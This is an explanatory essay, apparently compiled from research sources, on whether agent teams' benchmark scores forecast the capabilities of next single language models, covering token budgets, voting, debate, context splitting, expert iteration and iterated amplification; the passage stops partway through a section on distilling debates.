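# Multi-agent system performance as a preview of next-generation single-model capability

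## Teams of agents, single models, and the argument that one predicts the other

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task. In most current systems, each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ordinary software passes text between the agents. Developers build these teams because a team often does better than one agent running the same model. Some researchers think this advantage is temporary because the next model will do alone what now takes a team. If they are right, team scores can help predict what single models will soon be able to do. Those predictions would help people forecast AI progress and decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

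When the answer to a research question is scattered over many web pages, a model working alone searches, reads, searches again and writes its answer, all in one continuous text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides this work among several agents in its Research feature. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent analyses the question and devises a strategy, several sub-agents search in parallel, and a citation agent links the report to its sources.

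The gain from dividing work among agents can be modest. Anthropic's 2026 document describing Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% as a team on BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The difference of 2.8 points equals about a sixth of the questions the single agent got wrong. It may slightly overstate the team's advantage, because Anthropic corrected the two scores differently after finding that some answers came from unintended solutions, such as leaks. It marked the single agent's three affected answers wrong, but gave the team a second try at its eleven, and the team kept credit for eight. If all eleven had been marked wrong, the gap would be about 2.2 points.

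Eight months earlier, Anthropic had reported a much larger effect in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A team of agents scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on an internal test of research tasks. The team did best on questions that split into many independent searches. It used two models, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers.

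A model is one set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for calling the model. A single agent is one model working in one continuous context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A team is several model instances with separate contexts that divide, repeat, check or discuss the work. They may all run on the same weights. Separate contexts matter because, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, each sub-agent explores its own aspect of the question and passes only the most important material to the lead agent.

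Researchers call the computation used to run a model inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train it. A team usually uses more of it than a single agent, since several instances are reading and writing. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much compute the agent could use before stopping. To isolate the effect of teamwork, an experimenter needs a matched budget, meaning that the team and the single agent get the same amount of money or the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

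Distillation and reinforcement learning could each give a single model a team's abilities. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate the outputs of another model or system, such as a team's transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. A model that has learned by either method to do alone what previously needed a team has internalised the team's work.

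### The preview argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A team gets more out of a model than a single agent does.
2. Developers can turn what the team does into training data, or into a reward, for one model.
3. Developers have reason to do this, and they do it within about a generation.
4. The delay is short and regular enough to forecast with.

Forecasters and people who set risk thresholds should therefore treat an agent team's score today as an early estimate of the next single model's score. A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. If a team crosses one now, a single model will probably cross it soon.

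The claim that teams get more out of a model can mean that a team scores higher regardless of how much compute it uses (the weak reading), or that it still scores higher when a single model gets the same compute (the strong reading). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, made this distinction in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). He expects a consensus among several models to beat any one of them, but asks whether it also beats letting one model think for longer. The weak reading is enough for forecasting. If a high-compute run of today's model shows what a low-compute run of the next one will do, it hardly matters whether the compute went to teamwork or to one long chain of reasoning. But the forecast then doesn't depend on anything specific to teams.

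Developers can already use teamwork among models to train a single model. *AgentArk* (2026) presents a method in which several models reason together and one model is trained on their reasoning, so that the gains are "shifted forward" from use to training. The trained model's capacity, however, limited how much it could learn from the group.

Developers have a financial motive to build a team's abilities into a single model, because a team costs extra every time someone uses it, while they pay for training once. It is less clear how long a "generation" lasts. Brown told No Priors in June 2026 that OpenAI was releasing a model every two or three months. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how agents acquire their abilities, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) expect the present transition to last from 2025 to 2027. An argument that permits both time scales is very hard to refute, so a forecast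 based on it has to name a date or a particular model.

Team results are a regular predictor of single-model results only if the delay between them is consistent across kinds of task, not just short on average. This delay, or lead time, runs from a team's result to the first matching result by a single agent on the same test at a stated cost. If the lead time were three months for mathematics and three years for web research, team scores would still run ahead of single-model scores in both fields, but a forecaster would not know which delay to apply to a new kind of task.

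### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of this argument tend to merge three claims: that the gains from using teams are temporary, that training on team output ends them, and that team scores are useful forecasts. Forecasters want only the third conclusion, and it can be true without the other two.

Even if nobody trains on a team's output, developers will still build the next model with more compute and better methods, and it may match the old team's score. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, estimates that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, running today's model with 25 times the usual inference compute gives roughly the performance of a model trained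 with ten times the compute and run with the usual amount. Running a team is one way to use that extra inference compute, so the team's score would forecast the bigger model's score. The ratio is rough and varies by task. Larger models gain more from each token on harder and longer tasks, so the smaller model's team would be a less accurate guide to their performance there.

Brown's own example fits this pattern. In the spring of 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, on a budget Brown called "dirt cheap". Afterwards, people outside the company got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, an older public model, by having it list possible strategies and then explore the promising ones. Brown estimates that a general-purpose scaffold could have automated this for between $1,000 and $100,000. One instance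 would list the strategies and others would pursue them, much like a lead agent with workers. He did not attribute the newer model's success to training on such runs. The example is weak evidence for forecasting because the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, and nobody had run the expensive scaffold beforehand and published a prediction.

In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown makes the general claim behind the example. He calls test-time compute "a window into the future" and says that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, with the interval giving people time to prepare. That ten-thousandfold fall is consistent with his guess on No Priors that the cost of a result like the Erdős disproof drops ten- to a hundredfold with each release. Four releases a year at tenfold each would produce it. Brown is well placed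 to make such guesses, but both figures are rough, and he presented neither as a measured trend. His abstract for another talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, lists multi-agent methods, scaffolds and longer chains of thought as ways to improve performance with more inference. Brown's is the closest published statement of the preview argument, and it doesn't rely on the premise about training on teamwork.

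A team's score can also predict the next single model's score even if teams keep their advantage. If a model scores 60 alone and 70 as a team, and its successor scores 70 alone and 80 as a team, the old team's score predicted the new single model's score exactly, and teamwork still adds 10 points. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The experiment repeatedly distilled the joint output of several models back into each of them, then had the improved models collaborate again. On average the individual models improved by 8.0% and the team by 14.9%. Training on team output improved the single models, as the preview argument requires, but the team's lead also grew.

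The usefulness of team results for forecasting depends on why later single models match them. If the reason is that developers train models on team transcripts, forecasts should be good where developers can collect and grade a team's work and poor where they cannot. A developer that runs strong teams in private would also know something about its own next model that outsiders do not. If the reason is general progress, a team is just one form of elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, and a single agent with the same budget might predict the next model equally well.

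### Who expects what

Sang and colleagues give the most systematic account of how abilities move into the model. They write the older, "pipeline-based" kind of agent as $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy of a model with weights $\theta$, meaning the rule by which it picks its next step, and $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is hand-written logic that determines how that step becomes the action $a$. In the newer, "model-native" kind, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$, meaning that the agent's policy is just the model's policy. They say reinforcement learning drives the change, and give as examples planning, which OpenAI's o1 model internalised, and tool use, which its o3 model internalised.

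Sang and colleagues expect collaboration between agents to become "model-native" too, but most of the work they review under that label still involves several agents. Researchers train the members of a team together, teach one model to play several roles, or let a trained system choose how many agents to use and how to connect them. Distilling a whole team into one model is only one of the approaches they cover. They expect handcrafted workflows to disappear, but still foresee a need for software that schedules resources and manages communication between agents.

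Brown also expects better models to replace many scaffolds, yet sees a continuing use for teams of agents. In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called harnesses "a crutch". He recalled that engineers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get reasoning behaviour, until reasoning models made those systems unnecessary and in many ways harmful. He predicted that many of the scaffolds people were building on top of reasoning models "will also just be replaced by the reasoning models". Yet he was leading OpenAI's multi-agent team at the time, and in the same conversation he compared current AIs to cavemen who could achieve far more by cooperating and competing in their billions. He criticised earlier multi-agent research for relying on hand-made heuristics, which he thought would not scale. He also argued that smarter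 models would still have a reason to work in teams, because one chain of reasoning is serial and waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on the Stanford lecture, Liu adds that parallel attempts finish sooner but may use compute less efficiently than one well-directed search.

Others expect teams or scaffolds to become more important. In its account of the Research feature, Anthropic argued that once individual models are intelligent enough, teams become essential for further gains, much as human societies advanced far faster than individual humans did. Zhang, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, thinks that existing models are "severely underutilized" and that evaluations focused on the raw model miss what it can do with a scaffold. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) argues for teams whose members come from different developers. In one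 of its experiments, adding a purpose-built agent raised a team's accuracy from 40% to 53%, although that agent scored only 19% by itself. Such results are a problem for the preview argument, because a single developer's next model will not necessarily have the abilities that other developers' agents contribute.

*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, has evidence for both sides of the argument. Custom scaffolds could become counterproductive as the underlying model improved, but the developer's own scaffold kept an advantage, which the study attributes to training the model together with that scaffold. It still proposes a team, with agents from different providers taking turns, because a single agent explored less as its session went on.

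Will Brown (not to be confused with Noam Brown) of Prime Intellect, a company that builds training environments for agents, takes a position in between. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, he expects models to learn to manage their own context, calling sub-models when needed. Such a system is still a team under the definitions above, because the sub-models work in their own contexts. But the model's weights now determine whether a team is formed, and a test that records only the model's name would list the score as a single model's.

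## Where a team's advantage comes from

The preview argument starts from the premise that a team gets more out of a model than a single agent does. At least five things can produce this gain:

- The team spends more tokens.
- It makes several attempts at the task and selects one.
- An instance that starts with a fresh context checks the work.
- Several contexts together hold more text than one.
- The members are different models, or have different information.

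Most real teams combine several of these advantages. The team in Anthropic's 2025 test had extra tokens, separate contexts and two different models, so its 90.2% gain doesn't show how much each contributed. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, note that Anthropic attributes much of the gain to extra compute. The mix matters for forecasting because a single model could learn to supply only some of these advantages itself.

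### More tokens

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so longer reasoning gives it more steps to work something out. Five agents that each think for 1,000 tokens have five times as many steps in total as one agent that stops at 1,000. But a developer can also let the single agent think for longer, and reinforcement learning already trains models to do so. The gain is specific to teams only if a team still does better than a single agent that uses the same total number of tokens.

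Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in succession, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a given composer. They took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and ran four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to divide it among its members.

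The experiments used five team designs. In the sequential team, which is the closest to a single agent, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry them out in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. Of the other two designs, one divides the question into parallel subtasks and the other gives the workers different roles. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two collections.

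| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because none of the systems reasons usefully at 100 tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average. Its lead over the sequential team stays at three to four points from 1,000 tokens on, but its lead over debate shrinks to 0.6 points at the highest cap. At that cap, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, did better in some teams than alone. Its ensemble scored 71.9% on FRAMES against 69.2% for the single agent, and its debate scored 45.8% on MuSiQue against 42.8%.

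The experiment gave each system the same token limit, but the systems used different amounts. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 per FRAMES question when it worked alone, 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in an ensemble. The ensemble used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent, and both scored 26.3%. This makes the case for the single agent stronger than it appears from the table. It also means that working in a team can lead a model to use more of its token limit than it would alone.

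Gemini's thinking-token counts were unreliable. On MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359, hardly more than with a cap of 1,000. A team makes several calls, so it produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal cap. Tran and Kiela therefore tried a prompt that told the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. At the 10,000 cap, this raised Flash from 33.8% to 36.9%, so it went from trailing debate by 1.6 points to leading by 1.5. The same prompt mostly lowered Qwen3's scores.

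Tran and Kiela also found that wording affects the scores. When they swapped common phrases in the MuSiQue questions, Flash's single-agent score at the 1,000 cap fell from 33.1% to 32.6%. When they had a model fully rewrite the questions, the score rose to 35.8%. They suspect that models had memorised the originals, but memorised questions should get harder when reworded. A shift of two or three points is as large as many of the differences between systems in this literature. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team in every version.

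Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that team members write on the basis of $C$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

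Messages that summarize the full context can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so an ideal reader of the full context will make no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages.

Real models are not ideal readers, which limits what we can conclude about them from the theorem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a similar result in *PACE*, that messages add no information about the answer when all agents start from the same evidence, but points out that it doesn't rank a debate against repeated attempts using the same amount of computation. A model with limited computation can improve just by working longer on evidence it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. The theorem does rule out the explanation that a team succeeded because discussion among identical agents with identical evidence created new evidence.

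### Several attempts and a way to choose

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.2$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k = 10$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. Assuming that a perfect checker picks out the correct attempt is realistic in formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof.

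A single model could in principle learn to achieve this gain, since its own weights produced the successful attempt. Training that makes such attempts more likely raises $p$, and if $p$ reached 0.89, one try would succeed as often as ten do now. Of the five sources, this one fits the preview argument best, because today's pass@10 becomes a target for the next model's pass@1.

The formula applies to a single problem. It overestimates success when applied to an average over problems of differing difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

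Imperfect checkers reduce the gain further. Let $\tau$ be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after $k$ attempts is

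$$S_k = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts do not improve it. If $p = 0.2$ again and the checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, ten attempts succeed with probability 0.69, compared with 0.89 for a perfect checker. Unlimited attempts succeed with probability 0.71.

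This ceiling can keep a weak model below a strong one no matter how many attempts the weak model makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming tasks until their code passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten. In cases like these, a team's score is a lower bound on what a better model will do alone, and the better model may score much higher.

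Where no checker exists, a system can take a vote. Suppose five independent voters answer a yes/no question, each correct with probability $p$. The majority is correct with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

A majority vote among five independent voters raises a 0.6 chance of being right to 0.68, but lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.32, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. When there are many possible answers, voting helps as long as the correct one is the most common. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under this condition, the vote's chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of independent voters grows. By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer is the most common, adding voters makes the mistake nearly certain.

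Selection is therefore often the weak point. Iyengar reports that at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's many attempts was correct for 98% of the MATH problems, while majority voting stayed near 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the source of those samples, found that all the selection methods it tried levelled off before 100 attempts. The 43% figure is more relevant for forecasting, because a single model can learn to give its most common answer on the first try, but it can learn from the rare correct attempts only if someone can identify them.

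### Whether discussion adds anything

In a debate, agents read each other's answers before they vote. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by running five copies of a model on seven question sets and comparing a vote on the first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the best debate setup 69.9% and the vote without debate 72.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. Voting's lead with Qwen came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate setup 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. The best debate setup beat the vote on four of the seven sets with Qwen, but on only one with Llama. Debate also took more computation, because the agents had to read each other's answers and reply.

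Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents simply count each other's answers. Suppose an agent's belief in the correct answer is $p$, held with the weight of $A$ earlier observations, and it then sees $n$ answers from peers with the same belief. On average $np$ of those answers are correct, so its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Ap+np}{A+n} = p.$$

Discussion changes individual agents' answers but not their average accuracy. The proof of this assumes that agents treat answers as votes and ignore the reasons behind them. The assumption would fail for an agent that can recognise a good argument.

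Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's treatment allows for debate to hurt accuracy as well as help it. Let $c$ be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent who is wrong, and $m$ the chance that it misleads one who is right. If these chances stay constant, accuracy moves towards $c/(c+m)$. With $c = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, that is 75%, so the same debate would help a model that starts at 60% and hurt one that starts at 85%. To gain from debate, the stronger model would need critics good enough to raise $c$ or lower $m$.

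Debate can also make agents more likely to share the same error. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, for three rounds. All five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. The debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent attempts scored 58.1% using 13,982.

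He also reanalysed the published results of nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's and part of a 260-configuration study by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten one attempt by a single model, and 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model also got several attempts. The other 70 remained, though in some of those comparisons the team may still have used more resources. Against baselines with several attempts or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average, but this average doesn't describe the field as a whole because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

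### Checking with a fresh context

When an agent rereads its own reasoning, any mistake it made is still in its context. A second instance can start with only the question and the proposed answer, and work forward without the assumptions that misled the first.

The evidence that a fresh context helps is mostly indirect. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed an artificial task in which agents had to choose among four candidates, and the facts they all shared favoured a wrong one. When an agent had picked the wrong candidate and then read that its four peers had done the same, it changed its answer 4% of the time. That rose to 63% when he replaced the peers' messages with text from unrelated questions. Reading a mistaken consensus seems to make an agent keep its wrong answer, which is a reason not to show that consensus to a checker. But the experiment used a small model, and an agent that abandons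 a wrong answer may not find the right one.

Repeated checking works when most judges catch most mistakes, but a fresh context doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, with eight different language models judging each answer. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight accepted the wrong answer. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra checking achieved almost nothing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judgements did help, adding 4.8 points when the system had 64 candidate answers to choose from.

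Mistakes also become harder to catch as models improve. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed a standard set of tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a weak model makes so many errors that a large share of its passing programs are wrong, even though each error is easier to detect.

A single model can learn much of the skill of checking, including how to set its first attempt aside and start again, but it cannot learn to be unaware of what is in its context. Software can clear the context between writing and checking, but under the definitions used here, the model then counts as a team of two.

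### More text than one context holds

Every model can take only a limited amount of text into account, and most use very long texts less well than short ones. A team can divide the text among its members. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) work out when this helps. They consider an input of length $N$ split evenly among $w$ agents and track three quantities: the total work of all agents, the number of messages, and the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which roughly determines the waiting time.

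Their most general theorem is that a single agent can carry out any team's procedure with the same total work, up to a constant factor. The agent writes the members' turns one by one in a single text, labels each entry with its member, and on each turn attends only to the entries that member would have seen. A team of identical models therefore has no computational power that one model lacks. But the single agent needs a context long enough for everything the team reads and writes. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

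Splitting the input has different effects on different tasks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse three.

- **Looking up one item.** Each agent searches its own part, and the one that finds the item reports it. The number of messages doesn't grow with the length of the input. Splitting lets the team handle more text but saves no steps, because a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can already find an item in a single step.
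- **Tracking a changing state.** An example is deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. For 11100100, four agents take two digits each and report 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means odd. Pairs of agents combine these into 1 and 1, and a last step gives 0, so the number is even. The longest chain of steps shrinks to about $N/w + \log w$, while the number of messages grows in proportion to $w$.
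- **Following a chain of facts.** To find the boss of George's friend, the team has to identify the friend before anyone can look up the boss. A question with $k$ links takes about $k$ rounds however many agents there are, and about $k$ messages when the facts lie with different agents.

They also prove that if a team can do a task with a fixed number of messages, regardless of input length or the number of agents, then a single agent can do it in a fixed number of steps. So a team can't save time on longer inputs without communicating more, and the chain of facts shows that communicating more doesn't guarantee that it will save time.

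Experiments with Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the theory. The model had to find one fact in documents of up to 100,000 words. A team whose members read separate parts found it almost every time. When several agents each read the whole document and voted, they missed it completely for some document lengths and positions of the fact. Voting works less well than dividing the work here because every voter has the same trouble with the long text.

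Tran and Kiela found a similar crossover when they damaged a model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent led the sequential team 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

How much of this the next single model can take over depends on its context. If the window grows, or the model uses it better, there is less reason to split the text. Training cannot make a model attend to text that doesn't fit in its window, but a model can learn to read in stages and keep notes, at the risk of leaving out something that matters later.

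### Different models and different information

Different models can correct each other if they fail on different problems, but they mostly fail on the same ones. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on MATH and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures had been independent. The pattern also holds for complete agents. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed on the same 26 of the 500 software problems.

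A single model can learn what another model knows if its developer is allowed to train on the other's output, but it can't learn in advance what only becomes available during the task. For example, one member of a team may have access to a company's database, or be able to run an experiment and report the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that pooling evidence can help only when the agents hold relevant evidence beyond what they all share. The benefit may appear only when they combine all their evidence. If three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, together they can work out whether the sum is odd, but any two of them could only guess.

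When a team's advantage comes from the information its agents have, a single agent with the same information may do better than the team. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's four-candidate task, each of five agents saw the shared facts and a third of the decisive ones. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same model with all the facts in one context was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens instead of 23,604. The agents mentioned all of their unique facts in only 6% of cases. Larger models would probably share more, but a developer who can put all the evidence into one context has little reason to split it among agents.

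### What the first premise can support

If a team's gain comes only from extra compute, its score previews what a model could do by thinking for longer, or what a better model could do with less compute. On Tran and Kiela's questions, a single agent with the same budget would usually have been a slightly better preview. Gains from repeated attempts also point to something the next model could learn, if someone can tell the good attempts from the bad.

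When a team's gain comes from outside information, it doesn't help predict what the next single model will be able to do. If a team scores higher because one member can query a medical database, the next model will match that score once someone gives it access to the database, and we can't predict from training trends when that will happen.

A forecaster can separate these cases with two controls before using a team's score. The first gives a single agent the same information and tools as the team. The second gives it as much compute as the team used, either in one long attempt or in several with a vote. If the team's lead disappears under the first control, it came from information; if it disappears under the second, it came from compute. The lead is evidence that the team's organisation adds something only if it remains under both controls. Anyone making the preview argument then has to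 explain how a single model would acquire that advantage.

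## Training one model on a team's work

A single model could acquire a team's advantage if training taught it to produce directly what the team worked out slowly. A developer builds a slow procedure out of a model, checks that it does better than the model alone, and trains the model to imitate it. The developer can then rebuild the procedure from the improved model and repeat. If $\pi_i$ is the model after $i$ rounds and $T(\pi_i)$ is the slow procedure built from it, then

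$$\pi_{i+1} = \text{imitate}\left(T(\pi_i)\right).$$

Researchers used this loop on board games years before they used it on teams of language models. In those games the slow procedure was a search through possible moves.

### Learning from a search

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced a version of the loop called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The slow "expert" was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position and plays the move it explored most. The "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move immediately, without looking ahead.

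In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the search looks for a good move in each one, and a new apprentice learns to predict what the search did. The new apprentice then steers the next search towards promising moves. In one round, the apprentice can gain at most the difference between its strength and the search's, and it usually gains less because it imitates the search imperfectly.

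After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained on, although the search simulated 10,000 games before every move and the network simulated none. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide a new search, which won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56%. In this clear example of the preview argument, the strength of the first search predicted the strength of the network trained on it, and the new search then surpassed that network by using it as a guide.

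The experiment also showed that a network can learn more from the record of a search than from its final choice alone. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the moves the search chose and another on how often the search tried each possible move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on frequencies was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between the two.

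DeepMind used the same loop for Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of human games. Its network learned to predict the moves its own search selected and the winner of each game. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, and the stronger search provided better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, in the same terms as expert iteration, with the search improving the network's choices by several steps at once.

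The rules of Go and Hex determine who won, an advantage most tasks lack. If a search favours a bad move, lost games eventually reveal the mistake.

### Learning from a group of copies

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) on the day the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in *Nature*. He described tree search as one example of "amplification", a way to get better decisions out of a model by calling it many times, and wanted to apply amplification to questions with no winner or answer key. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the idea into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification.

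In the slow procedure, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, a human $H$ works with several copies of the current model $X$. To answer a hard question $Q$, the human thinks of a smaller question that would help, asks a copy of $X$, and uses the reply to decide what to ask next. After $k$ such questions, the human writes an answer $A$. The model then trains on pairs of $Q$ and $A$, and learns to give the answer without the intermediate questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as repeatedly training a model $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$.

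At first $X$ answers at random, so it can learn only what the human can answer unaided. Once $X$ can answer simple questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and $X$ learns those next. Over many rounds, $X$ could approximate the work of an enormous team. It need not reason as the team did, though, because it is trained on the team's answers and may find a shortcut to them.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to predict where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 repetitions can be split into two about 32, and a short program did the splitting in place of the human. The models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the true answers. They needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions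 of correct answers, but they used about twice as much computation per question.

The method works only if several copies of the model can do better together than one copy alone. Otherwise, the model has nothing better than itself to imitate. The toy problems guarantee this because a program can always split them correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Later work on language models has mostly avoided this problem by using questions with known answers.

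### Learning from a debate

*AgentArk* applies the loop to the kind of debate described in the previous section. Five copies of a teacher model debate each question for up to three rounds, and a sixth agent summarises the result. The questions come from three collections of maths problems (MATH, GSM8K and MetaMathQA) and a set of medical exam questions (MedMCQA).

A separate 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compares the final answers with the answer key, and the pipeline drops reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. It prioritizes traces in which an agent made a mistake, read the others' criticism and corrected itself. Most worked solutions contain no mistakes, so a model trained on them sees few examples of how to recover from one.

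*AgentArk* compares three ways to train a student on these traces. The simplest is to imitate them. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a reasoning trace made up of tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, and $y^*$ the correct answer. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x) + \log p_\theta(y^* \mid r, x).$$

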